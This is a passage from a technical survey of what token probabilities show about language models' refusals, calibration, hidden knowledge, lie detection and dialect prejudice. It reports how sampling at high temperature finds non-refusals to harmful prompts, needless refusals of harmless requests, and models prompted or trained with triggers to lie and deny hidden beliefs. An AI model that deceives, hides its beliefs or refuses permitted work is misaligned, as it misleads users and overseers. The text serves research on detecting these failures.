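|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

Even at temperature 1, the default in many programming interfaces, ten samples were enough to find an alternative for 3 to 17% of the refused prompts. Not all of these alternatives are harmful, since the models also refused some harmless prompts.

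The risk of a non-refusal also varies across prompts. For harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of samples at temperature 2 were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt carried this risk, ten samples would include at least one non-refusal for 47% of the refused prompts, but they did so for only 25%. Many refusals are therefore very secure and a minority are weak, and the greedy reply doesn't show which are which.

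A model that refuses a request assigns high probability to refusal and leaves compliance in the low-probability tail of the distribution.

Unlikely first tokens can also begin a refusal. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's samples that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but refusals of all kinds fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%, because the model increasingly refused in other words, such as "I would advise against". A score based on standard openings would have shown refusal falling by a third. Most of the unlikely openings sampled still led to a refusal, so the probability of a non-standard opening overstates how likely a model is to comply.

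### A gate for greedy refusals

Refusal-gated decoding is meant to let people raise the temperature for more varied text without weakening refusal. It generates a few tokens greedily as a probe and, after each one, compares the text with a list of the model's known refusal openings. The probe continues while the text could still become a known refusal, as "I" could become "I cannot". Once the text no longer fits any of them, the method discards the probe and samples a new reply from the original prompt at the high temperature. If the text keeps matching, the method finishes the greedy reply and the user receives that refusal.

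The method discards the probe, so prompts that pass the gate get exactly the distribution they would have had without it. On average, the method raised the share of refusals under greedy decoding that remained refusals at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. It added 2.2 to 4.3% to the median response time for prompts the model doesn't refuse.

The gate mostly misses refusals with unusual openings, such as those that deflect the request or push back against it. The model started to comply before refusing in only 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals, so the gate rarely misses refusals for that reason. This is good evidence that in these models the opening usually determines whether the reply is a refusal.

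When the gate detects a refusal, it stops the sampler from drawing on the tail, but it doesn't change the model's probabilities. It therefore can't help with harmful prompts that the model already answers under greedy decoding, and it preserves mistaken refusals along with justified ones. On one test set of harmless requests at temperature 2, Gemma 4 E4B answered 76.6% without the gate and 68.5% with it.

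### Refusals of harmless requests

When a model refuses a harmless request, the useful answer may be in the low-probability tail of its distribution. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-8B's refusal to answer a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The first token of the reply was "I" with probability 60.8%, "As" with 20.7%, "It" with 16.1% and "Sure" with only 0.41%. By the 3/p rule, it would take about 730 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing "Sure" at least once.

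They used this observation to reduce needless refusals during decoding. Their method compares the model's next-token distributions with and without an instruction to refuse everything, then uses the difference to decide whether to make refusal words more or less likely. Refusals of harmless requests, averaged over three test sets, fell from 32.6% to 16.6% for Llama 3 8B, from 41.2% to 33.0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 14.8% to 7.9% for Qwen3-8B. All three models still refused more than 99% of harmful requests. Because the method leaves the weights unchanged, the models could already give many of the answers they had withheld. But it adjusts both likely and unlikely tokens, so the results don't isolate the effect of low-probability tokens.

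Conversely, a model that still answers a harmless prompt can have a needless refusal in the tail of its distribution. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They tracked the total probability the model gave to a list of refusal phrases when prompted with "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms." That probability reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, although the model's general abilities and the quality of its replies held up. The average over 300 ordinary prompts also rose sharply.

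Lu and colleagues use greedy decoding, which can't show a reply with a probability of 10%. Ten ordinary samples at temperature 1 would include at least one such refusal about 65% of the time. They interpret the rise in refusal probability as a hidden fragility, because a small change to the prompt or the decoding could turn an answer into a refusal. That is plausible, but they don't report whether the prompts with the highest refusal probabilities were the ones the model later refused. That comparison would show whether low-probability refusals predict later needless ones.

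## Honesty, confidence and knowledge that is never stated

Honesty is harder to read from token probabilities than refusal is, because refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases, while a false answer can begin with the same word as a true one. A model can fall short of honesty in several ways. The probabilities it assigns to its answers may not match how often those answers are right. The confidence it expresses in words may not match those probabilities. It may also give a wrong answer even when measurements inside the network suggest it has the right one. None of these failures is lying, which requires a model to assert something it believes to be false.

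### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when the answers it gives with 70% probability are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the chosen answer, and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|.$$

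Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and gets 45 of them right, an accuracy of 75%. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 22 right, an accuracy of 55%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

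A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. If the model had given all 100 answers a confidence of 0.67, its error would be zero, since 67 were right, but the right and wrong answers would have the same confidence. AUROC separately measures how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error also doesn't measure how probability is distributed in the tail. When an answer has a confidence of 0.9, the error is the same however the remaining 0.1 is divided among the alternatives.

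The first tests were easy to run because they used multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that pretrained models were well calibrated on such questions. Their work and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that later training on human preferences damaged this calibration.

### Calibration over meanings

When a question is open-ended, a model can word the same answer in many ways, so no single token settles which answer it gives. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It's Paris" with 0.25, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.15 and "The capital is Rome" with 0.20. The three answers that name Paris have a total probability of 0.80. The first token "The" has a probability of 0.35 but leaves the choice of city open. A model is calibrated over tokens if its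 probabilities match how often each token comes next in a text, and calibrated over meanings if answers with a total of 0.80 are right 80% of the time, however it words them.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer matches how often that answer is correct. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. For each question, they sampled 50 replies at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones.

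This kind of confidence can be estimated from repeated samples, without access to the probabilities. With 50 samples, the standard error on a share of 0.80 is about 6 percentage points. But someone who sees only one reply learns almost nothing about the model's confidence.

Pretraining never rewards calibration over meanings directly. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by pointing out that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple correction. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time, reducing its confidence to 60% lowers the loss by

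$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would help. They then assume that pretraining finds any correction that is easy to learn, for which they have only partial proofs.

To make such a correction, the network must estimate, before it chooses the first word, how likely it is to end up with a Paris-type answer. That is hard when the model reasons step by step, because the answer depends on working that it hasn't done yet. As the theory predicts, pretrained models that reasoned through maths problems were poorly calibrated. They were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

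Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Of three models in the Mistral 7B lineage, the one that had been fine-tuned on example replies and then gone through preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated. The pretrained model and the version that had only been fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated.

### Why later training rewards overconfidence

The difference between the training objectives explains much of this. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. A model trained to predict text does best by assigning exactly those probabilities. Now suppose that training rewards each right answer with one point and each wrong answer with nothing. A model that gives A with probability $c$ earns

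$$0.6c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.4 + 0.2c$$

points on average, which is highest when $c = 1$. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model to give A every time, even though A is wrong in 40% of cases.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that grading has a similar effect on whether models admit uncertainty. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would score −0.8 on average, and guessing would score better than abstaining only above 50% confidence. They recommend changing how the dominant benchmarks score answers, because adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive in place. On their account, a model can state falsehoods fluently without any aim to mislead, because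 training and evaluation reward guesses.

Recent measurements suggest that post-training still damages calibration substantially. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), it raised calibration error from 1.7% to 26.4% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 1.8% to 26.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. On 22,267 factual questions, the pretrained models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each. They gave low probabilities to their answers about obscure subjects, while the post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability of 0.95 or more. In these cases, post-training removed the warning from the model's distribution, so access to the final model's log-probabilities would not recover it.

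The harm to calibration depends on the kind of training and is at least partly reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the tokens of good answers, and 13.5% after reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 models in these experiments had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuning restored calibration they had lost. *BaseCal* (2026) corrects a post-trained model's confidence with signals from its pretrained counterpart. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) find that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, so they train the two separately. Their method matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning on maths and code and made models much less overconfident.

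### Label smoothing during fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can also damage calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three pretrained models on each of three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at a rate of 0.1. The table shows calibration error on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, without and with smoothing.

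| Fine-tuning data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4% → 9.4% | 11.3% → 7.3% | 34.3% → 12.5% |
| Tulu 3 | 9.6% → 2.8% | 5.0% → 1.2% | 34.1% → 2.0% |
| OpenHermes | 7.1% → 1.4% | 3.8% → 1.6% | 35.3% → 1.6% |

Smoothing reduced the error in every case, and accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. The view that training on next-token prediction preserves calibration applies to questions like those in the training data. Instruction datasets differ from a multiple-choice exam, so the errors without smoothing do not contradict that view.

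Smoothing helped smaller Llama 3 models less, which the researchers attribute to the size of the hidden state. They prove a lower limit on the output distribution's entropy, a measure of how evenly its probabilities are spread. This limit rises with the size of the vocabulary and falls steeply as the hidden state grows. A small model with a large vocabulary therefore can't become very overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct.

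Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this pattern, since it has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and benefited the most. The paper suggests that this is because Gemma 2 caps its logits. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own formula, in which smaller logits raise the minimum entropy and so should make overconfidence less likely.

Smoothing treats all wrong tokens alike, so it can improve calibration without making a model's ranking of unlikely tokens more informative. The repairs that Anshumann and colleagues tested are similar in this respect.

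### Confidence in words

A user who can't see a model's probabilities can ask it how sure it is, but the answers are often unreliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

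Studies disagree about whether a model's token probabilities or its stated confidence is better calibrated. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had a calibration error of 16 to 27%, compared with 3 to 11% for log-probabilities, but the researchers had first corrected the log-probabilities with a fitted temperature. Both measures helped predict when a model would decline to answer, and each contained information the other lacked. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which measure is better calibrated can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are identical.

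A model's activations may contain better-calibrated confidence estimates than the ones it states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model that predicts real events. When the model stated a confidence of 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, had a calibration error of 4.4%, compared with 9.3% for the stated confidence. The two distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both, so the probe improved calibration but not ranking.

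*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models fail to use an accuracy signal already present in their activations. Its method reads that signal and steers the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. Models can misreport their confidence without a motive, because nothing in ordinary training forces the words "I'm 90% sure" to agree with the probabilities behind the answer.

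### Right answers that never appear

A model can also fail to output facts it seems to have stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and who wrote particular books. For each question, they took one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers from a model, and used another language model to judge which were right. If the reference answer was not among the model's answers, they added it.

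They then scored every answer in several ways and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. If $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$ to question $q$, the knowledge that a score $S$ reveals is

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

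Two of the external scores used the model's probability of writing the answer, one with a correction for length and one without. A third, called P(True), was the probability the model assigned to "True" when shown the question and a proposed answer. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and answer together. The researchers trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so the probe could not simply memorise the tested facts.

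One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
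| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The correct answer, "Volvo Buses", was in the tail and had the lowest probability of the six answers. P(True) scored it the same as the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the probe ranked it first.

Across three models and four kinds of question, the probe always revealed more knowledge than the best outside score. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. P(True) always revealed more than the probability of writing the answer. The probability of a likely token, "True" or "False", in reply to a second question may therefore be better evidence of what a model knows than the probabilities of the unlikely tokens in its original answer.

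For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though none of the samples contained it. By the 3/p rule, an answer missing from 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.3%. Such cases still made up 7.2% of the questions when the researchers also required the reference answer's calculated probability to be below 1% and excluded questions where the samples included another right answer.

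The model would answer more questions correctly if it could produce these hidden answers. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right. Letting the probe choose among the samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer to the choices raised it to 32.0%.

"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. The probe learned from labelled right and wrong answers, an advantage the outside scores didn't have, and it may have learned what right answers to these kinds of question tend to look like. It also only had to recognise a supplied answer, which is easier than recalling one. In the Volvo example, it scored even the best answer below 0.5. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that a model may recall apparently hidden facts only when a question resembles the text it learned from.

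*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, rather than whether its answer is true. When a false answer comes from a strong but misleading association, the activations look much like those for a true answer, and standard detectors fail to tell them apart.

### Moving answers out of the tail

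Training can bring some of these answers into ordinary replies. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on factual questions that the models had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers rewarded only correct answers and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training data. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

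The original models could already produce most of the new answers. With one or two samples, the trained models often did as well as the original models did with 16 or 32, and with 256 samples the original models usually caught up. Among questions that a model first got wrong under greedy decoding, training fixed about 84% of those whose right answer had appeared in at least 65 of 128 earlier samples, about 52% of those where it had appeared in 9 to 16, and 6 to 13% of those where it had never appeared.

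Questions whose right answers were unlikely were also the most useful to train on. Those whose right answer never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. This depended on the model occasionally writing one of these answers during training, which the reward then made more likely. Training brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a set of much harder questions that the models rarely answered correctly.

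### A true answer in the tail is not evidence of a lie

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and "Canberra" 0.1. At least three explanations fit these numbers. The model may have learned a common mistake, with the truth as its second choice. It may be well calibrated and have guessed wrong this time. Or someone may have told it to lie, and the instruction may not have fully suppressed the right answer. Even a probability near zero for "Canberra" wouldn't rule out lying, since a model that lies reliably would put almost all its probability on the false answer.

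Comparing a model's answers under different prompts gives better evidence. If the model names Canberra as Australia's capital under a neutral prompt but Sydney when the prompt gives it a reason to mislead, ignorance can't explain the error. Studies of lying therefore usually keep only questions that the model answers correctly under neutral conditions. Even then, a role-play prompt may lead the model to adopt a false belief instead of asserting something it believes to be false.

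The probabilities at the position where a model answers can leave out what appeared in the network while it read the prompt. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) decoded the predictions forming in a Llama model's later layers as it read an instruction to lie about Australia's capital. At the question mark, those layers predicted "Canberra" with fairly low entropy. A few tokens later their predictions varied between New York, Sydney and Perth, and by the end of the prompt they had converged on Melbourne. In this example, the truth was prominent in the network before the reply began, whatever probability "Canberra" had at the answer position.

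### Log-probabilities and activations as lie detectors

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compared detectors with different levels of access to four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, and system prompts told them to be truthful or to deceive. The first detectors received only the text of the question and reply. Others also received eight numbers summarising the reply's log-probabilities, and then the activations from one or more layers.

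With 3,000 labelled examples, detectors without activations reached an average AUROC of 0.90, and adding activations from one layer raised the average to 0.98. A detector with one layer and only 100 examples still reached 0.92. But text alone was informative, with an AUROC from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma.

These results show that activations are more useful than a short summary of log-probabilities, but not that they are more useful than the full output distribution. Nearly all the benefit came from the last layer before the logits. Since the complete set of logits generally determines the final hidden state, an auditor with every log-probability might recover much of the same signal, though the experiment didn't test this.

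The advantage also shrank on other kinds of lie. Detectors with full access averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on new ones. In one new test, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions. Detectors did best on this test with log-probabilities alone, and adding activations made them slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that eight general numbers give a detector less opportunity to fit quirks of its training examples.

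Asking a model about its answer can reveal more than the answer itself. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their answers were to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend them. Models often reported that they could defend a deceptive answer more strongly than they believed it. Low reported belief identified deception with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when a prompt requested falsehoods, and up to 0.89 when deception arose without such a request. Reported belief stayed low when the researchers showed a model its answer again without the original instruction.

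This method needs only sampled text, so an overseer can sometimes detect deception without access to probabilities. But it relies on the model's report of its own beliefs. Some models trained to answer falsely when a trigger appeared, such as a female name or an informal greeting, reported high belief in their false answers. They may also have been lying about their beliefs, or they may have learned to give the false answers without believing otherwise.

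In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to separate these possibilities. They trained 13 models to hide beliefs that appeared in the models' private reasoning. One type of model believed the user was female and adapted its French grammar accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only replies in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

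Their log-probability detector uses 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, put to the model after the suspicious reply. For each question, a classifier receives the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The detector doesn't search the unlikely tokens of a lie for the truth. The Apollo probe reads activations during the reply, and the did-you-lie probe reads them while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The table shows each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies (0.5 for guessing), and AUROC, which doesn't depend on the detector's threshold.

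| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Log-probabilities detected prompted lies about trivia as well as activations did, but fell to chance on lies the models had been trained to tell. Training was not the only reason, because the log-probability detector and the Apollo probe were still near chance when the researchers prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender. Apparently, neither generalises to this style of lying. The did-you-lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline.

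A separate language model that read the trained models' reasoning along with their replies scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues caution that this was partly because they had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that no current detector can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

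## Values and prejudices in token probabilities

Researchers can't check a model's values against the world as they can a factual answer, so they can only measure a value in several ways and see whether the results agree. One way is to compare the probabilities the model gives to two rival answers, or to one word, such as "lazy", after two different texts. Another is to read what the model writes. Some tests make it choose from fixed options. Others let it answer freely and use a classifier to identify which side it takes, usually over many rewordings or repeated samples. The results often conflict, and researchers disagree about which to trust.

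### One tweet in two dialects

The most detailed case for reading probabilities concerns prejudice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. In the original technique, listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speaker. Because the message doesn't change, any difference in the descriptions reflects attitudes to the dialect.

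The version for language models, matched-guise probing, used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" for "I be". The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and read off the probability of an adjective $x$ as the next word. The adjective's score is

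$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)},$$

where $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the prompts with the $i$-th tweet in African American and in standard English. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with African American English. The researchers averaged over several prompt wordings, and also over a second set of tweets whose meanings didn't match. None of these prompts mentioned race.

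Because the score is a ratio, it can detect differences in the probabilities of very unlikely words. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.0012 after one version of a tweet and 0.0010 after the other, the score is ln 1.2, or 0.18, the same as for probabilities of 0.12 and 0.10. Detecting the smaller difference at two standard errors from sampled text would take about 220,000 replies in each dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve models from five families. The adjectives came from a list that psychologists have used since 1933 to record Americans' stereotypes of ethnic groups. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "white". The table lists the five adjectives with the highest scores and comes from the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

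| Model | African American English | Black people, by name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| RoBERTa | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic |
| T5 | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious |
| GPT-3.5 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
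| GPT-4 | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

For every model except GPT-2, the adjectives for the dialect were less favourable than any that Americans had chosen in the human studies. When the prompt named Black people, the same models' adjectives were more favourable than any in those studies. Training on human feedback seems to have changed only the adjectives for prompts that named Black people. GPT-3.5, which had this training, gave much more favourable adjectives for those prompts than its predecessor GPT-3 did, but the average for the dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2. Larger models showed less prejudice when the prompt named a race and more when it contained only the dialect.

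Both columns come from probabilities, so they compare two kinds of prompt rather than probabilities with written answers. Someone who asked the model questions about Black people would miss the prejudice whether they sampled its replies or read every log-probability.

A general bias against non-standard text doesn't seem to explain the result. Hofmann and colleagues ran the same test on other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on text with random errors, and neither explained the stereotypes. A single feature of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", was enough to evoke them, and text with more such features evoked them more strongly.

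### Jobs and verdicts

An association matters more if it affects decisions. When Hofmann and colleagues replaced the adjectives with occupations, the models associated African American English least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. They also simulated trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted the defendant in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

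Hofmann and colleagues inferred these verdicts from token probabilities, not from text the models wrote. They compared the probability of "convicted" with that of "acquitted", or "death" with "life", after correcting each for its probability in a prompt without a tweet, and counted the higher-scoring word as the decision. Suppose a model gives "life" a probability of 0.60 and "death" 0.10 without a tweet, and 0.55 and 0.12 with one. If the correction divides the second figure by the first, "death" scores 1.2 and "life" 0.92, so the decision is "death", although the model would write "life" more than four times as often. The difference between dialects is still informative, but 27.7% is not the rate at which these models would write a death sentence. The researchers didn't sample verdicts because RoBERTa isn't designed to generate text and some of the other models would have needed a jailbreak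 to answer.

### The same test on newer models

Those models date from 2019 to 2023. Tests on newer ones still find dialect prejudice, but it looks less uniform. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, repeated the probing on Llama 3 8B and found that the model associated both very good and very bad traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. Mistral 7B showed a different pattern. Three kinds of preference training hardly changed Llama's associations, and one kind hardly changed Mistral's, which supports the earlier finding about human feedback. However, Meta's chat version of Llama 3 associated most traits, good and bad, with standard English. When prompts named African Americans explicitly, every model's adjectives were unfavourable on average, unlike those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though Barnhart and colleagues warn that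 measurements with so few group names are noisy.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten open models on 260 sentences, using adjectives that might matter to a landlord, a neighbour or a roommate. Unfavourable adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard English, and favourable ones about 11% less probable. As a baseline, they replaced the dialects with trivial preferences, such as liking red or liking blue. The dialect scores were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the baseline scores, depending on the setting. The consistency of the effect across models is better evidence than its size. Unfavourable adjectives were more probable after African American English in nine of the ten models when the prompt concerned a neighbour, and in all ten when it concerned a roommate.

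Some of the scores are hard to read as judgements. In the roommate setting, African American English raised the score of "dirty" by 0.277, but it also raised "clean" by 0.203. "Dirty" therefore became 32% more probable, but its odds relative to "clean" rose by only 8%. For Nigerian Pidgin, which Abdullah and Orji also tested, "loud" and "quiet" rose almost equally, by 0.349 and 0.327. If the model associated Pidgin speakers with noisiness, the score of "loud" should have risen and the score of "quiet" should have fallen.

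Averages can also mislead. Abdullah and Orji found that the average score over all adjectives was negative for speakers of standard Nigerian English as neighbours and roommates, and from this they conclude that the models penalise these speakers. But the average was negative mainly because unfavourable adjectives became less probable, which favours the speakers.

Abdullah and Orji suggest that unfamiliarity plays a part, since the varieties that the models predicted worst also had the highest scores for unfavourable adjectives. The correlation is 0.92, but it is based on only four varieties.

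Written answers can reveal the prejudice as well. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three chat models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated each tweet alone, they gave the version in African American English lower ratings for good traits and higher ratings for bad ones. Most differences were small to moderate, and the largest, including the one for articulation, were 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. The gap usually grew when the models saw both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by 52% on average. It grew less consistently in other versions of Llama.

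In the side-by-side test, naming the dialects widened the gap further for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding, but naming a dialect is different from naming a race. Log-likelihoods also revealed differences that the written ratings missed. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes gave both versions the same intelligence rating but assigned that rating a higher probability for the standard version.

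### When the answer letter is in the tail

Many multiple-choice tests of a model's knowledge or opinions count the letter with the highest first-token probability as its answer. This works if the model starts its reply with a letter, but a chat model may start with "Sure" or decline to answer. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.95, "C" 0.03 and "A" 0.01. The test records C, even if the written reply is "Sure, I'd choose A." Both letters were unlikely first tokens, and their ranking may not match the choice the model makes a few words later.

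*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in six chat models. The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when the models were told to give only a single letter.

| Model | First token and text disagree | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
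| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

On 414 survey questions about public issues, disagreement between the first-token probabilities and the written answers reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. Refusals explained much of this, but not all. The prompt could also distort the probabilities more than the text. When the instructions included a sample question with the line "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token probabilities favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable when the researchers varied the questions. First-token and written answers were equally stable only for the one model in which they matched.

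This problem affects matched-guise probing less, because its prompts stop where an adjective naturally comes next. It also compares the probability of the same word across two prompts instead of comparing different words after one prompt. But if a chat model is more likely to object than to finish the sentence, the adjectives will have low probabilities there too, and those probabilities may have little to do with what the model would write.

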